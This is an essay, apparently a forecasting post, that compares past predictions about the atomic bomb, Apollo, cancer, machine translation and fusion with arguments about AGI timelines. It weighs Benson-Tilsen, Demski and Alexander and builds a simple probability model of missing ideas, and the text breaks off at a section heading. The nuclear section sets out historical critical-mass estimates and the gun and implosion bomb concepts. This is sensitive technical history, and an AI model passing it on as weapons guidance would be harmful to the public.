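In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. This process, fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Physicists soon had good arguments that fission would not make a bomb. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, which absorbs too many of the neutrons. Slowing the neutrons with water makes them better at splitting the rare form, uranium-235, but each step of the reaction then takes about a ten-thousandth of a second. That is so slow that the uranium would blow itself apart before releasing much more energy than an ordinary explosive.

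Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Britain, accepted this argument in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* but pointed out that it did not cover nearly pure uranium-235. Fast neutrons could keep the reaction going there, and each step would take only a few billionths of a second. In 1939, Peierls had published a theory of the *critical mass*, the smallest amount that could explode. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he had put no numbers into it because physicists knew the quantities only roughly.

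He and Frisch then assumed, as a best guess, that each nucleus presents a target of 10⁻²³ square centimetres, its *cross-section*. A neutron would then travel 2.6 centimetres on average before it hit one. The critical radius would be 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres, and a sphere of that size would weigh about 600 grams.

The true critical mass of a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 50 kilograms. In Frisch and Peierls's formula, the radius is inversely proportional to the cross-section, so a cross-section twice the true value gives an eighth of the true mass. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless calls the analysis fundamentally sound. The error didn't change the conclusion, because an aircraft could also carry 50 kilograms of uranium.

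Britain's MAUD Committee (1941) reported that its members had started with "more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb could be built. They expected to have the material for one by the end of 1943, from a plant costing about £5 million. The Americans, who took over most of the work, had enough uranium-235 about a year and a half later than that, and their whole project cost around $2 billion. The committee greatly underestimated the cost but was right that the bomb would work. It also admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because less than a critical mass doesn't explode.

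In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, and proved that a chain reaction could sustain itself. The reactor used slowed neutrons in natural uranium. It was a proof of concept for making plutonium, another possible bomb material, but not for an explosion. According to *Technical Review to August 1944*, part of the official history of the Los Alamos laboratory, in April 1943 there was still an extremely small chance that an efficient explosion was impossible. Nobody had yet measured how many neutrons a fast fission releases. The physicists relied on theory, which was good enough for the uranium bomb. They fixed its design in February 1945 and saw no need to test it before using it, according to a Department of Energy history.

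Los Alamos had to abandon its gun design for a plutonium bomb. In the uranium bomb, a gun fired one piece of the metal into another. The laboratory planned to do the same with plutonium, at up to 3,000 feet per second, which was close to the limit for guns. Early results from tiny samples were encouraging, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that theory and experiment agreed that either material would detonate in a suitable design. But some of the plutonium in a reactor absorbs an extra neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously. Its stray neutrons would start the reaction too early, and the two pieces would melt before they came together. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of this, and measurements on plutonium from a reactor confirmed it in the summer of 1944. The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July, although its designers had by then shown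 that the gun itself worked well.

The alternative was *implosion*, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium squeeze it until it becomes critical. John von Neumann had made the idea much more attractive in late 1943, but nobody knew how to make the squeeze even enough. An explosion spreads outwards from where it starts, and the experimenters had hoped that starting it at several points around the ball would be sufficient. But photographs showed jets of material shooting ahead of the rest. *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'* quotes a gloomy forecast from inside the project, in which the test fails late in the year and George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives work, "goes nuts and is locked up". His group and others solved the problem with blocks of faster and slower explosive that bent the separate waves into one converging wave. The test succeeded on 16 July 1945, one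 day less than a year after the laboratory abandoned the gun.

So one project included a uranium bomb that was nearly an engineering problem and a plutonium bomb that still needed new ideas. By the definitions used here, the plutonium bomb had never left its research stage, and the people working on the gun had misjudged it. A proof of concept with reactor-made plutonium would have shown the mistake, but the laboratory did not receive workable amounts until March 1944, when builders were already working on the huge production reactors at Hanford, Washington. Managers had hedged by also supporting a uranium bomb and some implosion research. The case also shows that a research stage can be short when many able people know exactly which problem to solve.

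### Apollo and the war on cancer

In May 1961, when President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, American astronauts had spent a total of fifteen minutes in space flight. Time magazine reported that nobody could forecast the radiation storms that might kill a crew, and that the lunar surface might be dust, solid rock or something like popcorn. Engineers knew how to find these missing facts by sending probes. Unstable combustion in the engines of the Moon rocket's first stage was a harder problem. Engineers had no adequate theory of it, so they set off small bombs inside running engines and changed the fuel injectors until the disturbances died away.

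*The Moon Project*, published in The Harvard Crimson in 1963, was too pessimistic about the date of the Moon landing. It reported that scientists inside and outside NASA expected the project to miss its 1969 target, and that 1971 was more realistic. Astronauts landed in July 1969. Cost estimates at the time of the article ranged from $20 billion to $40 billion, and NASA later put the total at about $25 billion.

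Campaigners for cancer research wanted to repeat this success. In December 1969, a full-page newspaper advertisement told President Nixon that he could cure cancer, and quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society: "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Farber thought only the will, money and planning were lacking. In 1970, Congress resolved unanimously that the country should conquer cancer by 1976, its 200th anniversary (Rettig, 1977, *Cancer Crusade*). Senator Ralph Yarborough remembered experts testifying that a billion dollars a year would reveal the cause and the cure within a decade.

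Farber had some reason to be confident. He had pioneered the drug treatment of childhood leukaemia in the 1940s, and by 1970 doctors were curing some children with combinations of drugs. But leukaemia is a cancer of the blood, and success against it was weak evidence that solid tumours of the lung or bowel could be cured too.

The best-known objection came from Sol Spiegelman, a biologist at Columbia University. In mid-1971, he said in Time's *The Politics of Cancer* that trying to cure cancer at that point might be like attempting a Moon landing "without knowing Newton's laws of motion". Later writers sometimes change this to Newton's laws of gravity, and they often leave out his "might be".

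Spiegelman was right that basic knowledge was missing. When Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, researchers did not yet know that damage to a cell's own growth-control genes can make it cancerous. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* notes that nobody would have expected Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop to find the first such gene within ten years. Such discoveries later led to new drugs. *Genome Chaos, Information Creation, and Cancer Emergence* credits the Act with stimulating much basic research, and lists imatinib for one form of leukaemia, a vaccine against cervical cancer, and immunotherapy among the field's successes. The American death rate from cancer, adjusted for age, has fallen by about a third since 1991, partly because fewer people smoke. But *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* points out that cancer was still the country's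 second-leading cause of death after half a century.

In 1971 the most useful test was whether doctors could trace failures to their causes. They often could not say why a drug cured one patient and failed in another, and had no list of core elements for a general cure. Experts' public statements could have misled an observer, though. Rettig found that nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute or the scientific community publicly called the 1976 target preposterous, although most biomedical scientists later opposed the Act.

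Casadevall and Fang (2016) argue in *Moonshot Science* that moonshot projects succeed when scientists already understand the basic science, citing the atomic bomb, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and AIDS drugs. AIDS fits their argument less neatly than they suggest. Decades of work on related viruses helped researchers identify HIV in 1983 and regulators approve a first drug in 1987. But in 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years, and more than forty years later there is still no licensed HIV vaccine. The same basic science was enough to produce a drug but not a vaccine, and people learned this mainly by trying to make both.

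### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954 an IBM computer in New York translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. Linguists at Georgetown University and programmers at IBM had given it 250 words and six rules of grammar. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown group, predicted that machines might be translating several languages in important fields within five years, perhaps three.

The demonstration was real, but the organisers had chosen sentences that suited the program. Ordinary text is far more ambiguous. If each word in a 20-word sentence has two possible translations, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, even before counting different word orders. A bigger dictionary makes this worse, because it adds further meanings for common words. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave an example in 1960: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen is a playpen,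 because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. He argued that a machine would need a whole encyclopaedia to make such choices, and dismissed the idea of giving it one as fanciful.

By the mid-1960s US agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation. They asked a committee known as ALPAC, led by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to review the results. In its 1966 report, the committee concluded that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people, and that nobody could predict when this would change. It included samples of recent output and noted that the sentences from 1954 were easier to read, so ten years of money and staff had brought little visible progress on ordinary text.

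The simplest advance test would have been to give the 1954 translation program sentences that its makers had not seen. The makers knew it would fail at once, but they could not tell whether adding words and rules would solve the problem. Adding them was enough for some narrow purposes. From 1977, for example, a Canadian system translated weather forecasts between English and French, which was possible because forecasts use a small vocabulary and repeat the same kinds of sentence.

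General translation succeeded with different ideas. In the late 1980s a group at IBM stopped writing rules and used the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e that gave the largest value of

P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor is the probability that somebody would write e in English, and the second is the probability that f would be its French translation. The computer estimated both by counting words in a very large number of sentences. Google offered a service of this kind from 2006. In 2016 it began replacing the service with neural networks, which learn to turn whole sentences in one language into sentences in another, and reported that this cut errors by more than half for several pairs of languages.

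Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs knowledge of the world, but wrong to assume that people would have to write it all down for the machine. A neural network can learn much of it from text. The mathematician Warren Weaver had outlined the idea of using statistics for translation in 1949, four decades before it worked, but computers were then far too slow and almost no text was in a form they could read. A field may therefore already have an idea it needs but lack the equipment to make it work.

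ALPAC was right that the field was not ready. It also recommended continued research on language and computers, but American funding for machine translation almost disappeared for more than a decade. The loss of funding may have delayed the later methods, though probably not by much, since they depended on faster computers and digital text.

### Fusion power

A fusion reactor would join nuclei of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and use the energy this releases. The fuel must be hotter than 100 million degrees, which makes it a *plasma*, a gas of charged particles, and the plasma must stay together long enough to react. Hydrogen bombs had shown by 1952 that people could release fusion energy. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that somebody would find a way to control its release within two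 decades.

British scientists thought they were close to controlled fusion in January 1958, when a machine called ZETA produced bursts of neutrons. John Cockcroft, who directed the laboratory, told reporters he was 90 per cent certain that the neutrons came from thermonuclear reactions in the hot fuel, as intended. Within months his own staff showed that they came from a different process. Plasmas were unstable and leaked heat in ways that nobody had predicted, and researchers needed decades to learn how to limit this. The hydrogen bomb had shown that fusion could release energy, but not that anyone could confine the plasma.

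Later fusion forecasters could reasonably blame a lack of money. A 1976 US government plan gave different dates for different budgets, and expected that the smallest budget would never lead to a power plant. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but it then cut the programme's funding. These forecasts depended on money that was not provided. Lack of money does not explain what happened at the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers to squeeze a small capsule of fuel. In 1972 John Nuckolls and his colleagues calculated that a laser pulse of about a kilojoule might be enough to break even. The facility had nearly two thousand times that energy available, and computer simulations predicted that it would ignite the fuel by 2012, but the capsules released only a few kilojoules.

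Physicists at the National Ignition Facility spent ten years finding out why their earlier predictions had failed, and redesigned the capsules and the laser pulses. Before the experiment of 5 December 2022, they used a model that combined simulations with earlier results to estimate a 74 per cent chance that the fuel would release more energy than the lasers delivered. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15. The prediction test had therefore gone from a clear failure to a modest success. The experiment was still far from being a source of power, because the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid and fired about once a day, and a power plant would have to fire several times a second.

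Most well-funded private companies use magnets or other methods instead, and several of their leaders say that the science is settled and only engineering remains. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has good evidence for part of this. At a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per unit of volume grows with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives sixteen times the power. In 2021 the company and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a large magnet that reached 20 tesla, much stronger than earlier magnets of this kind. SPARC is the company's next machine, and its designers predict that it will release about eleven times as much energy as it takes to heat the plasma, or at least twice as much if the plasma holds heat considerably worse than they expect.

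They base this mainly on a formula fitted to measurements from earlier machines, which is a reasonable method as long as SPARC's plasma behaves similarly. No magnetic machine has yet released more fusion energy than its plasma absorbed in heating. The company plans to start SPARC in 2027.

A power plant needs several things that no such experiment will demonstrate, including a supply of tritium. A plant burns about 56 kilograms of tritium a year for every gigawatt of fusion power, and the world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms, so each plant must make its own. It can surround the plasma with lithium, which produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron. But each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons always escape or hit something else. Designers therefore add beryllium or lead, which release two neutrons when a fast one hits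 them. Calculations suggest a plant would make only slightly more tritium than it burns, and nobody has tested a complete system in a working reactor. Nobody has yet exposed a reactor wall to years of fusion neutrons, which are more energetic than those in ordinary nuclear reactors.

The developers' claim is therefore plausible for producing more fusion energy than the heating takes, but premature for selling electricity. Nobody can name an idea that a power plant definitely lacks, but the existing ideas cannot be relied on either. Much the same is true of the large quantum computers that the US government wants. In 2023 Helion, another American company, agreed to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028 and to pay penalties if it fails. The contract shows how confident Helion's managers and investors are, but it does not settle whether the developers are right, because a company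 that hopes to be first may accept a bad bet that a bridge builder would refuse.

### Errors in both directions

People who declared a field ready too early usually based the claim on a real success. Langley had flown models, Farber had treated leukaemia, and Dostert had translated sixty sentences. Each success covered only part of the goal, and the rest needed a new idea. People who saw readiness too late often had a sound argument about the wrong design. Newcomb's calculation was valid for machines that fly at a fixed speed. The early case against the bomb was valid for slow neutrons, and Bar-Hillel's objection was valid for knowledge that people write down by hand. An optimist should therefore check whether every core element has a proof of concept, and a pessimist should look for an assumption that another design could avoid.

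| Forecast | Expected date | Result | Missing idea at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, 1903: human flight | In 1–10 million years | About ten weeks later | None that the Wrights lacked for a short flight |
| MAUD Committee, 1941: material for a uranium bomb | End of 1943 | Mid-1945 | None |
| Dostert, 1954: useful translation in several languages | 1957–59 | General services from about 2006 | Learning from translated text |
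| Bhabha, 1955: controlled fusion energy | By 1975 | First net energy from a capsule in 2022, no power plant yet | How to hold or compress the fuel well enough |
| Harvard Crimson, 1963: Moon landing | 1971 | 1969 | None |
| US Congress, 1970: conquest of cancer | 1976 | Not achieved | How cells become cancerous, and much else |

The forecast dates were off by about two years when no idea was missing and the forecaster knew the subject, and by decades when an idea was missing. Six forecasts are too few to establish a rule, and implosion is an exception because its missing ideas took only a year to find.

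Hindsight also makes the missing idea look more obvious than it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had supposedly ended. He then asked how likely they would have thought that ending if they hadn't known it. They gave it a higher probability than people who were given no ending, even when it was false. Similarly, anybody listing the core elements of machine translation today would include learning from examples. In 1954 a careful person would probably have listed a dictionary, a grammar and a fast computer, and found all three within reach.

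Some people have altered the evidence. In 1914 the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss made short flights in Langley's machine after his workers had modified it, and the Smithsonian then presented it as the first aeroplane capable of carrying a man. *The Wright Smithsonian Controversy* describes how a friend of Orville Wright's photographed the modifications.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. Writers still quote Newcomb's doubts about flight because the Wrights flew soon afterwards. They rarely mention the scientists who said, correctly, that exploding dynamite in the sky over Texas would not bring rain. Newcomb recalled that enthusiasts had ridiculed them. He warned that past wonders are no reason to expect a particular one that people have long sought and never found. The optimists about flight had a poor record too. Hiram Maxim gave up on a flying machine after spending $100,000, and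 Clément Ader failed with French government money. Success stories are just as selective. The Manhattan Project was the only atomic bomb effort to succeed in the Second World War, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), although French, British and German scientists had started from the same discovery.

A list written in advance avoids some of this bias. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 a panel of judges assembled by Richard Albright found that fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. Engineers in that field were repeatedly making the same kind of component smaller and cheaper. Such a list still reveals only one of the two errors, because it omits whatever the forecasters wrongly thought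 impossible or never thought of.

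## From "no known obstacle" to "soon"

Many people who expect AGI soon do so partly because they can't name anything that would stop it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers have already overcome several obstacles that once stood between AI systems and AGI.
2. None of the remaining obstacles looks hard.
3. Many capable and well-funded people are trying to build AGI.
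4. So somebody will probably build it within a few years.

In February 2023, staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, stated a strong form of the second premise. They wrote that they could think of no obstacle that would last more than six months once people tried to remove it, and that they saw a significant chance of AGI within five years. They asked readers who believed in a major obstacle to say so, but not to describe it. That restriction may have been prudent, since they wanted to slow AGI down, but it also made their claim hard to check.

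The first premise has held up well. One reader told the Conjecture staff that AI would be nowhere near AGI in twenty years because it couldn't cope reliably with unfamiliar situations, citing the slow progress of self-driving cars. Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a more recent example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). Early that year, a team from the Wharton business school fitted curves to measurements of AI capabilities and predicted that progress would slow. The next model released beat their forecast.

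The second premise is harder to defend. The Conjecture staff wrote that language models constantly make things up and that nobody knew how to prevent it. More than three years later, in *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander still listed this among AI's limitations, along with confusion and a poor grasp of its own situation. The Conjecture staff could reply that an unreliable AGI would still be an AGI. But reliability matters for another possible obstacle, the gap between tidy test problems and messy real work. *what the hell happened with agi timelines in 2026*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists the nature of this gap among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Researchers have tried to measure the gap by letting AI managers run a real café and shop, which involves dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

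Even if nobody could name an obstacle, an idea could still be missing. People may discover that they lack an idea only when they try to do without it, as machine translation researchers did after 1954.

### Bridges and "we just need X"

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen objects that people have to construct intelligence. "Bridges don't hold weight just because there's nothing blocking them from holding weight," he writes. A bridge stands because somebody arranged its parts to carry the load to the ground. Similarly, most computer programs don't keep gaining new abilities, and nobody needs to find an obstacle to explain why.

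When Tsvi Benson-Tilsen repeated the comparison in his 2025 debate with Demski, Demski answered that steel is much more likely to become a bridge when people are trying to build one. He also asked whether the same reasoning was supposed to prove that bridges were a long way off. His reply is fair, because the comparison shows that having no known obstacle is different from having a design, but it can't show how long the design will take. Benson-Tilsen's case for a long wait also depends on the claims that general intelligence probably requires several ideas about algorithms and that there is no strong evidence that people already have most of them.

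Demski's reply relies on the third premise, that many capable people are trying. Benson-Tilsen accepts that if something is feasible, a large crowd will probably find a way to do it. But he calls it an accounting mistake to treat an idea as already available because somebody else will find it. If everyone reasoned like this, nobody would look for the idea. So the effort going into AGI may be a reason to expect a short research stage, but it doesn't show that this stage is over.

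Other people name a missing piece and say that AGI will follow once somebody supplies it. Benson-Tilsen has heard this about memory, continual learning, self-play, AI systems that do AI research, and several others. He replies that an idea can exist in a weak form that lacks most of the power people imagine it having.

His main example is *self-play*, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, without studying human games. Self-play never runs out of training data, and the opponent gets harder as the program improves. Evolution also made creatures compete with one another, but Benson-Tilsen thinks that this competition, and the play of human children, contain much more structure than a board game against a copy of oneself. He therefore doubts that the comparison shows self-play can take AI all the way to general intelligence.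 AlphaZero shows that self-play works when the rules are fixed and the winner is clear, but not what the equivalent would be for, say, learning to run a laboratory.

Memory is a similar case. A language model can write notes to itself and read them later, so in a sense it already has a memory. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander says one reason AGI might come late is that these makeshift notes might not make up for an inability to keep learning. To judge the claim that "we just need memory", we need to know what the memory has to do and whether any existing version does it.

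A weak form can also be the beginning of a strong one. Demski compared the language models of 2025 to the first aeroplanes and cars, and thought people's only mistake had been to expect every ability to arrive at once. Someone who watched both Langley's models and the Wrights' first aeroplane fly would have had trouble telling at the time that only the Wrights' aeroplane was such a beginning.

### Whack-a-mole with retries

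Mateusz Bagiński, who attended a live debate between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, borrowed an argument from disputes about AI safety. In those disputes, a pessimist describes a way advanced AI could go wrong, an optimist suggests a remedy, and the two repeat this with one problem after another. Eventually the pessimist says that this is like whack-a-mole, except that the first problem anybody misses may kill everyone. Safety would then require a systematic solution that also covers the problems nobody has thought of.

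Bagiński pointed out that Demski was playing a similar game with the shortcomings of language models. Whenever Benson-Tilsen mentioned one, Demski could suggest a plausible way around it. But after a few rounds, Demski should expect further shortcomings that nobody had yet described. Bagiński therefore thought that people who expect superintelligence soon need a systematic understanding of intelligence that deals with the shortcomings in advance.

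Demski had two replies. The first was that capability research is "whack-a-mole with infinite retries". If a training method fails, the developers can try another, so they don't need a general solution beforehand. The second was that the developers don't have to solve every problem themselves. If AI systems become good enough at the work that goes into AI research, those systems can speed up the search for whatever is still missing.

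The first reply answers the demand for a complete theory, because the implosion group at Los Alamos succeeded without one. But being able to retry only makes eventual success more likely. It does not show that success will come soon, and fusion researchers have been free to retry since the 1950s. Somebody also has to pay for the retries. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander describes how the airspeed record rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody had enough reason to develop the next one.

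To support a date, Demski needed evidence about how fast the developers hit moles, and he took it from two recent changes of method:

- A language model's first phase of training teaches it to imitate text, so at best it can do what people have written about at length. With ChatGPT, released in November 2022, OpenAI added training on people's ratings of the model's answers. This raised the limit, because people can recognise a good answer that they could not have written.
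- In September 2024 OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model. Its developers let such a model work through problems whose answers a computer can check, keep the attempts that succeed, and train it on them. The limit then depends on what computers can check, which in some subjects is well beyond human ability.

Demski concluded that developers can change their approach when the old one stops yielding results. He estimated that they make such a change about once every two years.

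Benson-Tilsen doubted that these were changes of the right kind. The ideas he had in mind "aren't things that you can just crank out", and most people never have one. He did not think the leading companies were working on them, so he thought the speed of their other work hardly mattered. Demski replied that fields differ greatly in how much they depend on such ideas. In his experience, a programmer can often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster through a series of small improvements. He expected AI to be more like this than like a science that depends on a genius, because developers can try an idea and see whether it works.

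They also disagreed over what recent progress was evidence of. Demski compared it to water rising behind a dam. The water had risen exponentially for a long time without reaching an inch, but it was now several feet deep, so he thought it was reasonable to worry that it would soon overflow. Benson-Tilsen answered that the water came from another dam upstream, which somebody had recently opened and could not open any further. He meant that models had improved by absorbing what people had written, which developers can do only once. Demski thought more of this water was still coming, and that it might burst a second dam by letting AI systems combine all existing research on AI.

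Listing more shortcomings and remedies won't settle this. If Demski is right about the kind of idea that is missing, two changes of method in four years are some evidence of how fast the search is going, whereas if Benson-Tilsen is right, they are successes at a different task. Benson-Tilsen can fairly say that the reasoning models of 2024 show no sign of the idea he is waiting for, but he has not described it precisely enough for an outsider to recognise it once somebody has found it.

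### How large a change AGI needs

Alexander argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) that even if language models can't become AGI, how far away AGI is depends on how large a change the field needs. Sceptics often say that the field needs a new paradigm and conclude that AGI is too far away to worry about, but on Alexander's argument this doesn't follow.

He compares AI systems to species, which may share a recent ancestor or only a distant one. He lists the landmarks on the way to today's models as neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017, training on human ratings in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist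 Gary Marcus, two prominent sceptics, usually say that the field went wrong with language models and transformers. On their view, AGI needs a change about as large as the transformer, or perhaps deep learning.

Alexander estimates how long such a change will take using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will probably go on for about as long as it already has, if we know nothing else about it. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so he expects an equally large advance in another nine years. He expects one as large as deep learning in sixteen years.

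He explains the reasoning in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* with a geyser. If you arrive at a random moment between two eruptions, you are as likely to be in the first half of the interval as in the second. More generally, if the last eruption was A years ago, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

A/(A + t).

The chance that the wait will be longer than t is one half when t equals A and three-quarters when t is a third of A. There is therefore a 25 per cent chance that the wait will be shorter than a third of A. If A is 9 or 16 years, a third of it is about 3 or 5 years, which are Alexander's figures. He therefore thinks that even somebody who insists on a new paradigm should see a 25 per cent chance of one by about 2029 or 2031.

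These figures assume that Lindy's law describes the median remaining time. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long detectable signals from other civilisations might last, uses the average instead. If the average remaining time equals the present age, A, the chance of waiting more than t years becomes (A/(A + t))², and the chance that the wait has ended reaches 25 per cent at about 1.4 and 2.5 years. Alexander's arithmetic is correct, and the median version he used is the more cautious of the two.

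The assumptions behind it are more doubtful. Someone applying the rule in 2018, a year after the transformer, would have given even odds of an equally large advance by 2019. By Alexander's own account, none had come by 2026. The formula gives a wait that long about a one-in-nine chance, so the delay doesn't refute the formula, but an estimate that can miss by so much is a weak basis for planning. The result also depends on which events one counts. On the same list, 43 years passed between networks with several layers and modern deep learning.

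The next large advance may also not be the one AGI needs. Alexander estimates the wait for *some* advance as important as the transformer. If AGI needs one particular idea, or three, the wait could be much longer. He expects that if scaling stops working, developers will spend a few months trying the many proposals they already have and then carry on from where they stopped. This could well happen if one of those proposals contains the missing idea, but nobody knows whether any of them does.

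He makes two good points about timing. First, ideas may get harder to find as a field matures, but the field usually also gains researchers, and he says the two effects have roughly cancelled out in the past. Because AI has gained researchers unusually fast, he treats the Lindy estimates as upper bounds. Second, five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building up to larger models. They now have the computers, so they could scale up a new method much faster.

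### The stated probabilities

Alexander, Benson-Tilsen and Demski have all put numbers on their expectations, but for different thresholds:

| Forecaster and date | What must arrive | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 | AGI that can change the world as humanity has | 3–10% within about 10–15 years, 40–45% in the 45 years after that, median about 2075 |
| Demski, early in the 2025 debate | AI that improves itself rapidly and without bound | 50–60% by about 2030 |
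| Demski, end of the 2025 debate | The same | About 30% before 2030 |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2025 | AGI, as in 2023 | About 0.5–1% by 2030 |
| Alexander, June 2026 | AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

Benson-Tilsen warned that his 2023 figures were little more than guesses. He was still defending a long timeline in November 2025, when he argued on the podcast Doom Debates (2025) about whether AGI was decades away.

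Demski lowered his estimate after counting past changes of method. At one change every two years, he could expect only one or two more before AI systems began to speed up research considerably. Superintelligence would then arrive before 2030 only if those one or two changes were enough, or if larger models alone were enough before the money for scaling ran out. He wasn't sure that either was plausible.

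### Waiting for an unknown number of ideas

Demski's count can be turned into a simple model. Suppose that AGI needs k more ideas, that researchers can find them only one after another, and that they find them at random times at an average rate of r a year. In t years they would find rt ideas on average, if there were always another to look for. The chance of finding exactly n is then e^(−rt)(rt)^n/n!. They fall short if they find fewer than k, so the chance that they have all of them within t years is

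1 − Σ e^(−rt)(rt)^n/n!, with n running from 0 to k − 1.

Take two missing ideas, five years, and one idea every two years, so that r is 0.5 and rt is 2.5. The chance of finding none is about 8 per cent and the chance of finding only one is about 21 per cent. That leaves 71 per cent for finding both. Other values give:

| Missing ideas | 5 years, one idea every 2 years | 5 years, one idea every 10 years | 20 years, one idea every 10 years |
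|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 39% | 86% |
| 2 | 71% | 9% | 59% |
| 5 | 11% | 0.02% | 5% |

So two people who agree that something is missing can reasonably give chances of 92 per cent and 0.02 per cent for the same five years. Even certainty that language models lack an essential idea doesn't show that AGI is distant. If exactly one idea is missing and the field finds one every two years, AGI is probably close.

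The table also shows how much Alexander's argument depends on only one idea being missing. His formula gives a 36 per cent chance that an advance as large as the transformer will arrive within five years, close to the table's 39 per cent for one idea at a rate of one every ten years. If AGI needs two such ideas, the table's figure drops to 9 per cent.

Demski's rate comes from only two events in four years. Even if both were ideas of the right kind, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from about one every sixteen years to nearly two a year. Both rates in the table are well inside it.

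Nobody knows k, so a forecaster should give each possible value a weight and average the results. Benson-Tilsen suggested something like this when he wrote that he might start with a mixture of Erlang distributions, the distributions of waiting times in this model. Averaging matters most for the near future. With five missing ideas and one found every ten years on average, the median wait is 47 years, not far from his own estimate. But the chance of AGI within 10 to 15 years is only about 0.4 to 2 per cent, well below the 3 to 10 per cent he gave. If there is a one-in-ten chance that only one idea is missing, the figure rises to about 7 to 9 per cent, while the median falls by only three years. A forecaster can therefore expect AGI to take decades and still take seriously the chance that it comes soon.

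The possibility that no idea is missing has an even larger effect on the forecast. Someone who gives it a 20 per cent chance must add the whole 20 per cent, allowing only for the time needed to build the system. Much of the disagreement about the next few years comes from different estimates of this probability.

The average also changes as time passes. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to one, two and five missing ideas, and to the two rates in the table. The chance of AGI within five years is then about 37 per cent. If five years pass without it, the forecaster should raise the chance of the slower rate from a half to about two-thirds, and the chance of AGI in the following five years falls to about 31 per cent. In this example, the evidence alone produces only a gentle decline. Benson-Tilsen asked Demski why his yearly probability would fall sharply after 2030 instead of staying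 around 10 per cent. Demski answered that failure by then would be some evidence against the present approach. His main reason, though, was that spending on computers could not keep growing so fast.

The model leaves out several things that can change the answer a lot, one of which is that researchers may not have to find the ideas in order. If they can look for all five at once, with an average wait of two years for each, the chance of having them all within five years is 65 per cent instead of 11. Benson-Tilsen thinks that many insights depend on earlier ones, which would keep the figure closer to 11, but he doesn't explain how he can tell this about ideas that nobody has had yet.

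The rate can also change. Benson-Tilsen would adjust his distributions for the number of people doing original research on AI. He accepts that AI tools could speed up this research, but doubts they will more than double its pace. If two ideas are missing, even doubling the rate from one every ten years to one every five would raise the chance of finding both within five years from 9 to 26 per cent.

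Developers would also need time to turn the ideas into a working AGI. If building the system takes two more years, they must find all the ideas within three years to finish in five. If two ideas are missing and researchers find one every two years on average, this cuts the chance of finishing within five years from 71 to 44 per cent. On the other hand, somebody may already have published a missing idea that looks useless on today's computers, just as Weaver's statistical approach to translation looked useless on the computers of 1949. Researchers would then be waiting for better computers, which may arrive much more regularly than new ideas.

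Finally, the probability given by the formula approaches 1 over time because the formula assumes that the search never stops. Benson-Tilsen thinks it could stop, which is partly why his forecast has a long tail. Civilisation might collapse before anyone builds AGI, or governments might agree not to build it and keep to that agreement for a long time.

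## Whether progress towards AGI can be predicted from its inputs

Some forecasters try to predict progress from the inputs to an AI system, mainly model size, the amount of training text, and the computation used for training, rather than by counting missing ideas. If these inputs reliably determined how capable a model would be, a company could plan the development of AGI much as a construction firm plans a bridge. Scaling laws are the best evidence for this view, because developers have used them to predict a model's loss before training it.

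### Predicting a model's loss

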